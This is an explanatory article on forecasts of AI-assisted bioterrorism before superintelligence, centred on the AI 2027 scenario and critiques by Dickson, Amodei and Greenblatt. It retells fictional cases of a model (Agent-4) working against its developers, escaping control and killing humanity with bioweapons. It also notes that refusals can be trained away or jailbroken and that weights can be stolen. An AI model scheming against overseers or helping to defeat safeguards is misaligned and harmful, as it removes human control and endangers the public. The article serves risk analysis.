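# Forecasts of AI-enabled biological catastrophe before superintelligence

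## What is being forecast and how

Forecasts of AI-enabled biological catastrophe are estimates of whether, and by when, people will use artificial intelligence to cause a deadly epidemic. Biosecurity specialists, AI researchers and generalist forecasters have made them. Many assume that AI will give real help with biological weapons some time before superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. They disagree about how long that interval will be and whether a catastrophe will happen during it.

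The premise does not depend on a particular view of how AI will develop. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, reviews how people predict the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Language models drafted most of the report, and its four authors directed and checked the text. It concludes that dangerous capabilities "may precede AGI under any definition", since a system can be very good at biology while falling well short of general intelligence.

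### How bad, and over what period

Forecasters use different thresholds for "catastrophe". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a survey by Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), defines the event as a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. A 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, *AI and biological risk forecasting key capability thresholds*, gives the survey's threshold as more than 100,000 deaths or more than $1 trillion in damage, which would also include an outbreak that killed fewer people but shut down a large economy. Other forecasters use a million deaths. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* describes a 2022 tournament with questions on both "catastrophe" and human extinction. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, sets its threshold for severe harm at $100 billion, which Righetti (2025) used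 as a benchmark in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*.

These thresholds are far above the harm any bioterrorist attack has caused so far. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people and remain the deadliest biological attack in modern US history, according to Transformer's early 2026 article *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* An attack 10,000 times as deadly would kill 50,000 people, half the 100,000 threshold. So a forecaster could expect the first AI-assisted attack quite soon and a catastrophe much later or never.

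The difference between the lower death thresholds matters less once an engineered epidemic is spreading. Righetti's central estimate for such an epidemic is 2.5 million deaths, with a 90% range from 100,000 to 10 million. By this estimate, nearly every such epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people and many would kill more than a million, but even the top of the range is far below extinction.

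Forecasts also need a stated period. Many give an annual risk, the probability that the event happens in a given year, but the question here is about the total risk over the several years before superintelligence. If the annual risk is *p* and stays constant, the chance of at least one event in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An annual risk of 1% comes to about 3% over three years and a little under 10% over ten. Two people who agree on the annual risk can therefore give quite different answers for the whole period because one of them expects superintelligence sooner.

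"Human-caused" could cover a laboratory accident as well as an attack, and an attack might not involve AI. The risk that AI adds is the difference between the estimated risk with the AI capability in question and the estimated risk without it.

### Four things a timeline may date

Sarma and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement about AGI dates to people forecasting different events. Some predict when the first system will have a capability, others when it will be widely used or when it will visibly affect society. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

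It helps to separate four dates when forecasting biological attacks: when a model first has the relevant knowledge, when attackers can use such a model, when someone tries to make a weapon with it, and when an attack succeeds and the disease spreads.

Forecasts that name different years can all be right if they are about different events. In one hypothetical case, a company finds in March 2027 that its unreleased model can guide a biology graduate through work that used to require a trained virologist. The company releases the model that summer with filters that successfully block such requests. In late 2028 another developer releases an equally skilled model that anyone can download. A small group that wants to cause mass deaths starts working with it in 2030 and fails. A second group tries in 2032, and its pathogen spreads. A forecast of 2027 would be right about when a model first had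 the capability, 2028 about when anyone could download such a model, 2030 about the first attempt, and 2032 about the catastrophe. If superintelligence had arrived in 2031, it would have come before any catastrophe, even though AI had been able to give real help for four years.

The downloadable model in this story is an open-weight model. Its weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own hardware and alter it without supervision. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* stresses that developers cannot contain such a model after release, and that others can retrain it to get past its built-in safeguards. Misuse is also harder to trace, according to IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions*, which summarizes an international review. The release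 of open weights is therefore a natural marker for the date of access, but an imperfect one, because an attacker might also use prompts to get around the refusals of a company's hosted model, or steal the weights.

The date of a first serious attempt depends more on people than on software. American universities alone produce nearly 10,000 PhDs in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet biological attacks are still extremely rare, according to an article in Transformer. An attempt can also fail at the last step, the release. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made sarin, a chemical nerve agent, and killed 14 people on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The same article suggests that a more competent release could have killed hundreds, potentially thousands.

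The four dates could fall within months of each other if many people want to cause mass deaths and lack only the skill. If hardly anyone does, decades could separate the first from the last. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments base the timing of their security measures on the earliest date, when the capability exists, because by the time it is widely used it may be too late. That is sensible advice, and someone who thinks a catastrophe is far off could still accept it.

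### Who acts, and what kind of help they get

These forecasts concern catastrophic misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to cause mass harm. An AI system might also use a pathogen for its own ends, without any human wanting the deaths. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats AI that acts against human control separately, as "loss of control", where systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. Loss of control would require systems capable of undermining human control, a propensity in them to do so, and a deployment that gave them the opportunity. Misuse doesn't require that propensity, because a person supplies the intent and the system only has to be useful and compliant (or made compliant).

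A forecaster can, without contradiction, expect no misuse catastrophe before superintelligence and fear that a superintelligent system would use a pathogen afterwards. AI agents, which plan and carry out long tasks using other software, make it harder to distinguish misuse from an AI system acting on its own. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, lists agents that run parts of a biological workflow with limited human involvement as a separate concern. An agent's actions still count as misuse if a person chose the goal, however little of the work that person did.

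The same brief distinguishes two ways AI could add to the danger. It could lower the barriers to entry, so that more people can do what specialists already know how to do, or raise the ceiling of harm, so that specialists can make something worse than anything now available. Lower barriers typically help a novice, someone with at most a basic science education, work with a known agent. A higher ceiling matters most for an expert, someone with professional training in the relevant biology, working on a new agent. The LessWrong post also covers the other combinations, separating basic from advanced support for each group, and its author expects AI to reach the four levels at different times. In a forecast, help for novices mostly changes the number of people who could attempt an attack, and help with new agents mostly changes the possible death toll.

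Two kinds of AI contribute to the risk. Chatbots built on large language models (LLMs) explain, plan and troubleshoot in ordinary language. Biological design tools predict or design proteins, genomes or other biological structures. The best known is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins. On their own, these tools are of little use to a novice. Transformer's writer, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, looked up a half-remembered protein in AlphaFold's database and could make little of the result. AI agents may help novices by choosing a tool, running it and explaining the results. Frontier Model Forum cites a RAND assessment from June 2026 in which LLM agents could already do the initial steps of picking and operating several biological tools. Most design tools are open-source and lack guardrails, according to Transformer. A forecast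 that covers only language models therefore leaves out part of the risk, and that part will grow if agents get better at using the tools.

### Scenarios, elicited probabilities and risk models

A scenario forecast is a dated, step-by-step story of how AI might develop. It does not give a probability. A prominent example is AI 2027, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025 and which Sarma and colleagues call a "scenario exercise". Writing a scenario forces an author to put events in order and say what causes what, which exposes gaps that are hard to see in a bare number. Readers can later check the story against events.

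A scenario that always follows the likelier outcome will leave out rare disasters, even when at least one of them will probably happen. Suppose ten disasters each have an independent 10% chance of happening during the interval. Each one probably won't happen, so the scenario will include none of them. This disaster-free scenario is more probable than any other single combination, but the chance that all ten disasters fail to happen is only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so it is wrong about two times in three. If a scenario contains no engineered pandemic, its author may think one is nearly impossible or may put the chance at 30%, and readers can't tell which without asking the author.

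Sarma and colleagues recommend treating AGI forecasts the way defence planners treat contingencies. Planners prepare for a war over Taiwan or an attack like that of 11 September 2001 even when they think it unlikely, because it is plausible and its consequences would be grave.

To get a probability, researchers put a precisely worded question to specialists, or to superforecasters, who are generalists with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, and report the median and spread of the answers. The spread shows how much informed people disagree, and repeating the question shows how opinion is changing. However, the answers are sensitive to wording. In one large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, but the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. Sarma and colleagues also see no empirical basis for deciding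 whose judgement deserves more weight, since AI researchers know the subject but are not trained forecasters, and the reverse is true of superforecasters.

Experience will also be slow to show which forecasts are right. If one forecaster puts the annual risk of a catastrophe at 0.3% and another puts it at 1.5%, the first should expect a decade without one with 97% probability and the second with 86%. Such a decade would favour the lower estimate by a factor of only about 1.13, even though the estimates differ fivefold.

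Those two figures are the median expert's answers to two different questions in the Forecasting Research Institute survey. The lower one, 0.3%, is the baseline risk for 2028. The higher one, 1.5%, is a conditional forecast, meaning a probability that assumes a stated event has happened. Here the event is AI matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Conditional forecasts are useful for making decisions but easy to misread. A forecaster who gives both numbers must think the condition is at most 20% likely, since a fifth of 1.5% is 0.3%. If the condition is met, that forecaster should raise the estimate to 1.5%. That skill may not account for the whole increase, because passing the test would also suggest that AI had improved at much else.

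A risk model breaks the event into steps and assigns a number to each. In a simplified example, 100,000 people have the skill to make a dangerous virus, one in a million of them tries in a given year, and one attempt in five starts an epidemic. Multiplying these numbers gives an annual risk of 2%. If only one in ten million tries, the risk drops to 0.2%. The method's main attraction is that two people who disagree about the total can find which step they disagree on, and a finding about one step (say, that AI doubles the number of people with the skill) can be used to update the total.

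The weakness of such models is that somebody has to guess the inputs, and the uncertainties compound. Righetti's model has six such inputs, and its 90% range for the annual risk without further AI help runs from 0.02% to 1.4%, a factor of seventy. The model also covers only part of the total risk, because it is limited to lone individuals and very small groups who engineer viruses, and leaves state programmes and anthrax to separate analysis. Experts with similar models can still disagree, and Righetti points to earlier work on nuclear terrorism in which they reached vastly different conclusions.

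The three methods also draw on one another. Righetti's inputs come partly from a forecasting survey and interviews with specialists, and Righetti also co-authored the Forecasting Research Institute survey. The LessWrong post ties its last threshold to the arrival of AGI, for which it relies on AI 2027, among other sources. Agreement between two of these forecasts is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two groups working separately.

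## The AI 2027 view: dangerous help early, no engineered pandemic before superintelligence

In the scenario forecast *AI 2027* (2025), AI can give terrorists substantial help with biological weapons about two years before superintelligence, but no terrorist uses it to cause a pandemic. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland, who tops the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, wrote the scenario with Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander.

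AI 2027 follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose models are named Agent-0 through Agent-5. The story splits into two endings in October 2027, after the company's researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, reaches superintelligence in December 2027 and loses control. In the "slowdown" ending, it shuts Agent-4 down, builds a more transparent series called Safer-1 to Safer-4, and reaches superintelligence in April 2028.

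In the forecasts behind *AI 2027*, 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI (the mode), not the median. An earlier milestone is the "superhuman coder", an AI that does any coding task as well as the best engineer at a leading AI company, only faster and more cheaply. It arrives in March 2027 in the story, but the median forecasts for it ranged from 2028 to 2030. The interval in *AI 2027* therefore ends earlier than it would in what its authors considered a typical future, which leaves attackers less time.

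### The biological timeline

Biology comes up in only a few passages, and most of them are a sentence or two long.

| Date in the story | Ending | What happens | Why no human attack follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Both | Agent-1 could give "substantial help to terrorists designing bioweapons" | OpenBrain has trained it to refuse |
| July 2027 | Both | In a test, Agent-3-mini gives amateurs very effective help | The weights stay on OpenBrain's servers and the model resists jailbreaks |
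| October 2027 | Both | The press reports Agent-4's extreme bioweapons capabilities | OpenBrain has not released Agent-4 |
| December 2027 | Race | Superintelligence arrives; the AI-enabled bioweapons people feared have "never materialized" | The text gives no reason |
| February 2028 | Slowdown | Safer-3 can plan the release of a mirror-life organism | It describes the plan only when testers ask |
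| Mid-2030 | Race | A superintelligent AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons | Does not apply: the AI is the attacker |

Agent-1's ability to help terrorists make bioweapons is a by-product. OpenBrain wants a model that speeds up AI research, and the one it builds also has doctoral-level knowledge of every field and can browse the web. AI 2027 does not specify which terrorists Agent-1 could help, with what pathogen, or how much more likely they would be to succeed.

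*AI 2027* goes much further in its July 2027 passage, where OpenBrain gives Agent-3-mini to outside evaluators a week before releasing it to the public. One evaluator fine-tunes the model (trains it further) on public data about biological weapons and finds it "scarily effective" at instructing amateurs. The government believes that terrorists who obtained the model's weights would have a significant chance of destroying civilization. OpenBrain releases the model anyway because customers can use it only on the company's servers, where jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) rarely work. Superintelligence arrives five months later in the race ending and nine months later in the slowdown ending.

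In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, testers ask an AI model called Safer-3 for the most dangerous thing it could do, and it offers a plan using mirror life that would probably destroy the biosphere. Mirror life is a hypothetical form of life built from mirror images of the molecules that existing organisms use, and immune systems might fail to recognise it. Nobody carries out the plan, and the company that built Safer-3 has superintelligence two months later.

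The only biological attack in either ending comes in mid-2030, when the AI that by then runs most of the world economy attacks humans because they are an obstacle to it. This is a case of loss of control, not catastrophic misuse. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, disputes that such an attack would succeed so easily.

The race ending also depends to some extent on the absence of earlier attacks by humans. In December 2027, people remember the warnings about AI-enabled bioweapons, see that nothing happened, and discount newer warnings that the AI is gathering power. A small attack in 2026 might have made them more careful.

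### Kokotajlo's reasons for the quiet years

The team published supporting forecasts on timelines, takeoff, computing power, AI goals and security, but none on biology. The explanation for the lack of an engineered pandemic before superintelligence comes from a written exchange after publication, in which a critic asked Kokotajlo how the world gets through 2025, 2026 and 2027 with no "super viruses".

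Kokotajlo replied that open-weight models in those years aren't good enough to make a super virus on their own. He said they could give people some help, but few groups are interested in making one. His view depends on the number of such groups. He would be "a lot more concerned" if he saw evidence of, say, ten groups that would love to build a super virus and lack only the know-how that language models could provide.

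He added the condition that expertise must really have been the bottleneck. If some group in the past decade or two had both the expertise and the motive and still produced nothing, something else stopped it, perhaps a lack of money, equipment or discipline, or fear of being caught. Giving know-how to ten more groups would then matter much less. So a list of ten hateful organisations would not be enough to change his mind without reason to think that no earlier group had both the motive and the expertise.

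The critic then pressed him on 2028 to 2030, arguing that if open models trail the best closed ones by a year, anyone could download an equivalent of Safer-3 by February 2029. Kokotajlo thought a minor developer might release an open-weight equivalent of the February 2027 model in 2028, though he wasn't sure of even that. He argued that by then superintelligent systems would probably catch the attackers or limit the damage. He said twice that he was not confident in this, and that the team had thought about the question only a little.

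His stated doubt was about the years after superintelligence arrives. He more firmly defended the forecast that no engineered pandemic would occur before then, but he gave no probability for it.

### What the argument depends on

Some of these premises are about AI: how far open models trail closed ones, how well refusals hold, and whether anyone can steal the weights. The forecast for 2027 also depends heavily on a premise about people, which is that few groups want to cause a pandemic.

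Kokotajlo allowed for open-weight models to lag the leading ones by about a year. In the scenario, OpenBrain finishes Agent-1 in late 2025, so with that lag an open-weight equivalent would appear around the end of 2026, 12 to 16 months before superintelligence. By the scenario's description, that model could substantially help terrorists, and its new owners could train away its refusals. Kokotajlo can correctly reply that substantial help is not the same as doing the whole job, but then the people getting the help have to do the rest. Whether anyone causes a pandemic in 2027 depends on how many such people exist and how capable they are.

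Agent-3-mini appears in July 2027. If open models lag by a year, an open equivalent arrives in mid-2028, after superintelligence in both endings. If they lag by six months, it arrives in January 2028, a month after superintelligence in the race ending but three months before it in the slowdown ending. The claim that terrorists never get a model this dangerous before superintelligence therefore depends on a few months' difference in the lag.

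Attackers might also steal a closed model. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), the scenario's supplement on security, uses a five-level scale adapted from RAND. A company at level 3 has a 95% chance of stopping a cybercrime syndicate, a terrorist organisation or a disgruntled insider from stealing its weights in a two-month attempt with a budget of up to $1 million. Dean expected the leading American start-ups to stay at level 2 until 2026. OpenBrain finishes Agent-1, a model that could help terrorists, in late 2025, so for some months it cannot reliably protect the model from theft by a well-funded terrorist group. In the story, Chinese government agents steal Agent-2 in February 2027, and the weights spread no further. That is plausible, since China has every reason to guard what it stole, but avoiding a catastrophe before superintelligence also depends on it.

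The number of willing groups doesn't depend directly on the pace of AI, but as AI improves, the relevant number may become how many individuals would try. Agent-1 might help an organised group that already has some skill, while Agent-3-mini helps amateurs, and there could be far more individuals willing to try than groups.

Suppose, for illustration, that each group with a good enough model independently has a 2% chance per year of causing a pandemic. With ten such groups, the risk of a pandemic is about 18% over one year and about 40% over two and a half years. If the chance per group is anywhere near that high, Kokotajlo's threshold of ten groups is a reasonable point at which to become much more worried.

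If AI progress were faster than in the scenario, security would probably fail first. Dean estimates that going from security level 3 to level 5, which protects against the most capable states, takes about 12 months even as a top government priority. Much of that work involves buildings, hardware and staff, so a company could have Agent-3-mini while it still had its 2026 defences. But attackers would have less time to use what they stole before superintelligence arrived.

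A slower version of *AI 2027* is safer in many respects, but it does not obviously have a lower risk of an engineered pandemic before superintelligence. The open-model premise would fail first, because open developers would have time to reach the level of Agent-3-mini while superintelligence was still some way off. The number of willing attackers would also have to stay low for longer.

### How the forecast has fared

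When the team reviewed its predictions in early 2026, Eli Lifland (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on the quantitative measures was roughly 65% of the predicted pace. Grouping the predictions into categories before averaging gives 58% to 66%, while the individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland preferred the lower range because 7 of the 15 individual predictions were about computing power and would otherwise dominate the average.

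Some of AI 2027's predictions were too high and others too low. The scenario predicted that the best model would score 85% on a standard coding benchmark by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion predicted.

Lifland graded the late-2025 claim about biology "on track", citing OpenAI's decision to raise its rating of its models' biological capability to "High" and Anthropic's move to ASL-3, its tier of stricter safeguards. These were company decisions about how carefully to treat their models. They fit the scenario well, since OpenBrain also regards Agent-1 as dangerous and relies on training it to refuse. They are weaker evidence that a terrorist would get substantial help from the models. Establishing that would take experiments with people.

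The prediction that no attack follows has hardly faced a test, since nearly every forecaster expected a year without an engineered pandemic.

Lifland also found the race between American companies closer than predicted. In the story, OpenBrain's rivals trail it by three to nine months, but in reality the leader was ahead by two months at most. The closer race also matters for biological risk, a connection not made in the grading. In *AI 2027*, keeping the most dangerous model away from terrorists is mainly one company's job. When several companies are at about the same level, an attacker needs only the model with the weakest refusals or the company with the worst security.

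In August 2026 the team repeated the exercise in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) and estimated that progress was at 70% to 90% of the predicted pace, with about 75% as a working figure. The two results are not strictly comparable, because the team had dropped some older predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores. It recorded two clear misses for mid-2026. As far as the team could tell, China had not merged its AI companies into a national project. OpenAI and Anthropic also did not deserve the level 3 security rating that OpenBrain has in the story, because they were not yet secure against current AI agents. The team acknowledged that security might be better for model weights alone, which matter most for keeping a model from terrorists.

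In the story, the passage from full automation of coding to superintelligence takes up 2027. Lifland calculated that at 65% of that pace it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, or from mid-2028 to mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff. Agent-3-mini comes about halfway through that passage, so its real counterpart would appear around mid-2029. With a one-year lag, an open-weight equivalent would follow in mid-2030, just as superintelligence arrived. In the original story, the same model would have come about seven months too late for terrorists to use before superintelligence. By this rough arithmetic, the February figures eliminate that already small safety margin.

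FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (April 2026) is a partly independent check on the scenario. FutureSearch is a forecasting company whose staff contributed their own, more cautious estimates to the scenario's timelines. The update's writer had found the story far-fetched in 2025 but a year later listed an unnerving number of parallels with real events. In the scenario, Agent-1 becomes good at hacking as a side effect of learning to code. In reality, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, a skill Anthropic attributed to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Anthropic also limited Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations, much as OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 to itself in the scenario.

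FutureSearch found the parallels striking but moved its median forecast for superhuman coders only from 2032 to 2031. It did not assess the claims about biology. *AI 2027* describes Agent-1 as having both hacking and bioweapons abilities, but the public evidence is stronger for hacking. A model can find a flaw in an operating system and prove it within hours, while there is no comparably quick and harmless way to confirm that a model could help someone make a weapon. The restricted release does support one premise of the quiet years, that a company will sometimes withhold its most dangerous model. The head of Anthropic's red team, which tests its models for dangerous abilities, expected competitors to have similar capabilities within six to eighteen months, so withholding a model may not help for longer than that.

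### Misuse in two related scenarios

*Situational Awareness*, a long essay that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, also expects AGI around 2027 and superintelligence soon after. Aschenbrenner worries a good deal about the misuse of AI, mostly by governments. The main danger he sees is that China steals the model weights or the research secrets behind them, and that the burst of research made possible by superintelligence produces new weapons of mass destruction, including biological ones. He proposes tightening security at the laboratories and bringing the work under a government project. The essay includes no dated scenario in which terrorists use a model weaker than superintelligence to start a pandemic.

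Aschenbrenner also expected open-source models to fall behind as companies guarded their methods. Had that happened, Kokotajlo's premise about open models would be much more likely to hold. But by August 2026, the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at about four months on one composite index, though the team suspected the true gap was larger. Chinese developers have released many of their strongest models with open weights.

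Joshua Clymer's short story *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years* (2025) is closer to the race ending of *AI 2027*. A misaligned model escapes its developer's control and later uses biological weapons against humanity. Human misuse plays almost no part in the plot. Clymer, like Kokotajlo and colleagues, was mainly trying to show how an AI system could take over, and a terrorist pandemic halfway through would have made it a different story. Its absence is therefore weak evidence that Clymer thought it improbable. Kokotajlo's exchange with the critic is more informative because he had to give reasons.

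## The view that a biological catastrophe could come first

The critic who pressed Kokotajlo was Andrew Dickson, who writes about open-source AI. Others share his worry, including the head of a leading AI company. They argue that the chance of a mass-casualty attack before superintelligence is high enough, and the possible death toll large enough, that forecasts and government plans should include one. Most of them don't predict that such an attack will happen, and none of the main proponents has put the odds above one half.

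### Once anyone can download the model

In a post on the forum LessWrong, Dickson (2025) called it "untenable" for scenarios such as *AI 2027* to ignore open-source AI. If a closed model becomes dangerous in one year and open-weight models trail by about a year, he argued, then anyone can have an equally dangerous model the year after, but the scenarios don't describe what happens next. Dickson found the term "open source" once in *AI 2027*, in an aside about activists, and never in Clymer's story. He considers open models a valuable public good, but thinks forecasters who expect them to disappear, or expect governments to ban them, should explain how.

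In his view, a lag doesn't make open models safe, because refusals, filters and monitoring can't stop someone who runs the model privately. He developed the point in a February 2026 follow-up.

Open models are also available to many more actors. The governments and companies in *AI 2027* may behave badly, but they generally want the world to keep functioning. Dickson worries about people who don't, and about countries such as North Korea, Iran and Russia, which may never train a leading model but could do a lot with one that is a year old. These countries might be more willing to use it if they feared a permanent shift in global power. That fear would grow as superintelligence approached, so their past restraint may not predict how they would act in the period before it.

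Kokotajlo answered that, for the years to 2027, few groups want to make a pandemic virus and open models couldn't do all the work for them. Dickson replied that this didn't fit the abilities of the models in *AI 2027*. He also asked how a rogue AI could be terrifying in 2027 but not worth mentioning in 2028, when the public would have equally capable models.

For the later years, Kokotajlo argued that AI would progress so fast that superintelligent systems could by then catch attackers or limit the damage. Dickson asked for research showing that a one-year lag would make open models irrelevant. Kokotajlo pointed to the scenario's own forecast of how fast AI takes off, and said he wouldn't trust a survey because hardly anyone had thought seriously about the topic. He also conceded that the race ending would realistically include first strikes on rivals, including terrorist groups, if they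 seemed a real threat. The team left this out because it had little space and didn't think the detail was worth including.

That largely answers the charge of inconsistency. How dangerous a model is depends on the defences in place at the time, so the same model could be terrifying in 2027 and manageable in 2029. But putting those defences in place would then be a major event that the story leaves out. In his follow-up, Dickson argued that by about 2028 they would amount to surveillance of most users of open models worldwide, backed by military force. He doubted that any country could do this alone. He also pointed out that AI could already give some help with biological weapons in early 2026, when no superintelligent defenders existed.

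Much of this dispute is about the years after superintelligence arrives. Dickson's case that a biological catastrophe could happen before then is stronger if open models trail the leading closed models by less than a year. In July 2026 the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 came close to the performance of the leading American models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

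A commenter on Dickson's post doubted that an engineered virus would end civilization, because people take extreme measures against a deadly disease. But they thought a pandemic traced to an open model would greatly change the course of AI. If so, a scenario that wrongly leaves out such an attack may also get the date of superintelligence wrong.

### Skill and murderous motive

Kokotajlo's forecast depends on few capable people wanting a pandemic. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave a reason to expect more such people in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He thinks people rarely have both the ability and the motive to kill on a very large scale. Someone who could release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a disciplined personality and a promising career to lose, and such people seldom want to kill strangers. People who do want to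 usually lack the training or the patience.

Amodei lists some exceptions. Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years. Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher, seems to have sent the anthrax letters of 2001. Aum Shinrikyo had skilled members. None of them used a contagious agent, and Amodei thinks this is because even they could not make or obtain one. That explanation fits Aum better than Ivins, who worked with dangerous microbes professionally and may not have wanted an epidemic.

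He fears that AI will supply the missing ability. His main worry is interactive help rather than any particular fact. A model could guide an average person through a process lasting weeks or months and help solve problems as they came up, much as technical support does. An unstable loner would then have a virologist's ability without the stable life that usually comes with it.

An invented example shows why the link between skill and motive matters. Suppose 100,000 people can make a dangerous virus, and each has a one in ten million chance of trying in a given year. On average, there would be one attempt per century. Now suppose AI gives ten million more people the ability to make a serious attempt, and each has a one in a million chance of trying in a given year because they are less settled than professional virologists. There would then be about ten attempts a year, roughly a thousand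 times as many. The larger number of people accounts for a factor of 100, and their different motives account for a factor of ten. A forecast based on how rarely virologists try would miss the second factor.

By mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements suggested that its models might double or triple the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. In January 2026, Amodei thought that models were probably approaching the point where, without safeguards, they could guide someone with a degree in science or engineering, but not biology, through the whole process of making a biological weapon.

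He doubts that an attack would come as soon as one becomes widely possible. But over a few years and millions of people, he sees a serious risk of a major attack, possibly with millions of casualties. In the same essay, he says that "powerful AI", which is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work alone for weeks, could be only one or two years away. The few years over which he adds up the risk could therefore extend well past its arrival. For this reason, the essay supports preparing for an attack more strongly than it supports expecting one before superintelligence.

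In his follow-up, Dickson objected that Amodei, too, had left out open models, although most of the defences Amodei proposed work only on closed ones. In a July 2026 statement for Anthropic, Amodei agreed that open models may carry more risk than closed ones. He worried that a sufficiently capable model might let attackers weaponize a pandemic-level virus quickly, while defence would take years. He still opposed banning open models and called for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Such testing would have to be global to work, so China would need to take part.

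### The Senate warning of 2023

Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, gave the US Senate a more specific forecast. Anthropic had spent six months studying with biosecurity experts whether language models could supply the specialised knowledge needed to cause biological harm. Models at the time could fill in some of the harder steps, but incompletely and unreliably. Extrapolating two to three years ahead, he saw a substantial risk that models would fill in all the harder steps "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place".

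Amodei's forecast was conditional and concerned what AI would be able to do between mid-2025 and mid-2026. He did not predict an attack. The passage from his spoken remarks quoted in Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* omits the condition, so the warning sounds more definite there than in the written version.

The capability forecast was roughly right, perhaps a little early. In January 2026, halfway through the period, Amodei judged that models were approaching the necessary knowledge or might already have it. Outside evidence was mixed. A 2024 RAND study found that language models did not significantly improve attack planning, while another in December 2025 found that current models could guide users through technical steps of weapons development. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) cautions that the two studies used different methods and measured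 different outcomes, so better models may not fully explain the contrast. According to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported in October 2026 that the models it tested gave better answers to biology questions but still struggled to complete a laboratory design task from start to finish.

Amodei's warning is hard to assess because it described what he expected without guardrails, and Anthropic and some other companies did add them. What their public models would help with in 2026 therefore doesn't show whether he was right. Open-weight models provide a closer test.

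*How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed five cases of users who hid their countries while asking for help enhancing pathogens or toxins. Someone might hide their country just to get around a regional restriction, so these cases don't establish that five people wanted to cause an epidemic. In October 2026, Stephen Casper and colleagues still treated the first major AI-enabled terrorist attack as a future event. Their Belfer Center paper, *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, made nine falsifiable predictions about how it may occur.

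### Greenblatt's estimate for open models

In 2025, Anthropic said it couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make biological weapons. Soon afterward, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimated that if developers released models with that ability as open weights, there would be about 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than if only well-guarded closed models had it.

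Greenblatt's estimate of 100,000 expected deaths a year comes mostly from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which he takes to have killed about 30 million people. Most years would have no epidemic. He thought open models would raise the annual chance of such a pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of 0.1 points would account for 30,000 expected deaths a year, and reaching 100,000 through COVID-sized pandemics alone would take about 0.33 points. Rarer but much worse pandemics could make up some of the difference. He called the estimate quite uncertain because it depends heavily on the number of at least slightly competent bioterrorists.

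One reader calculated that epidemics and pandemics since 1900 have killed an average of about 2.4 million people a year, scaled to today's population. Greenblatt's estimate would add about 4% to that.

Greenblatt's bioterrorism estimate of 100,000 expected deaths a year amounts to $100 billion to $1 trillion in annual damage, at $1 million to $10 million per life. He doubted that the ordinary economic benefits of open release would be that large. Yet he thought such releases probably did more good than harm, because outside researchers could use the models to study AI safety and the public would become more aware of what AI can do. Both could reduce the risk of AI taking over, which he put at roughly 30%. He expected takeover and other causes to kill perhaps 20% of humanity. Over three years, his bioterrorism estimate comes to 300,000 deaths, or about 0.004% of the world population, so even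 a tiny reduction in the larger risk would outweigh it. Still, he would not campaign for these releases, because they would certainly do harm and might not bring the expected benefits.

But he thought open release would probably be bad once models could make AI research progress about 1.5 times as fast, or could copy themselves and survive without human help. He was also more inclined to oppose it once they could greatly speed up research on new biological weapons. For models at the earlier level, he thought much better screening of DNA orders could remove most of the biological risk.

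Someone can take the danger very seriously without expecting a catastrophe. Greenblatt, for example, estimates an added annual chance of 0.1% to 0.33%, or between 0.3% and 1% over three years.

### A scenario built around an attack

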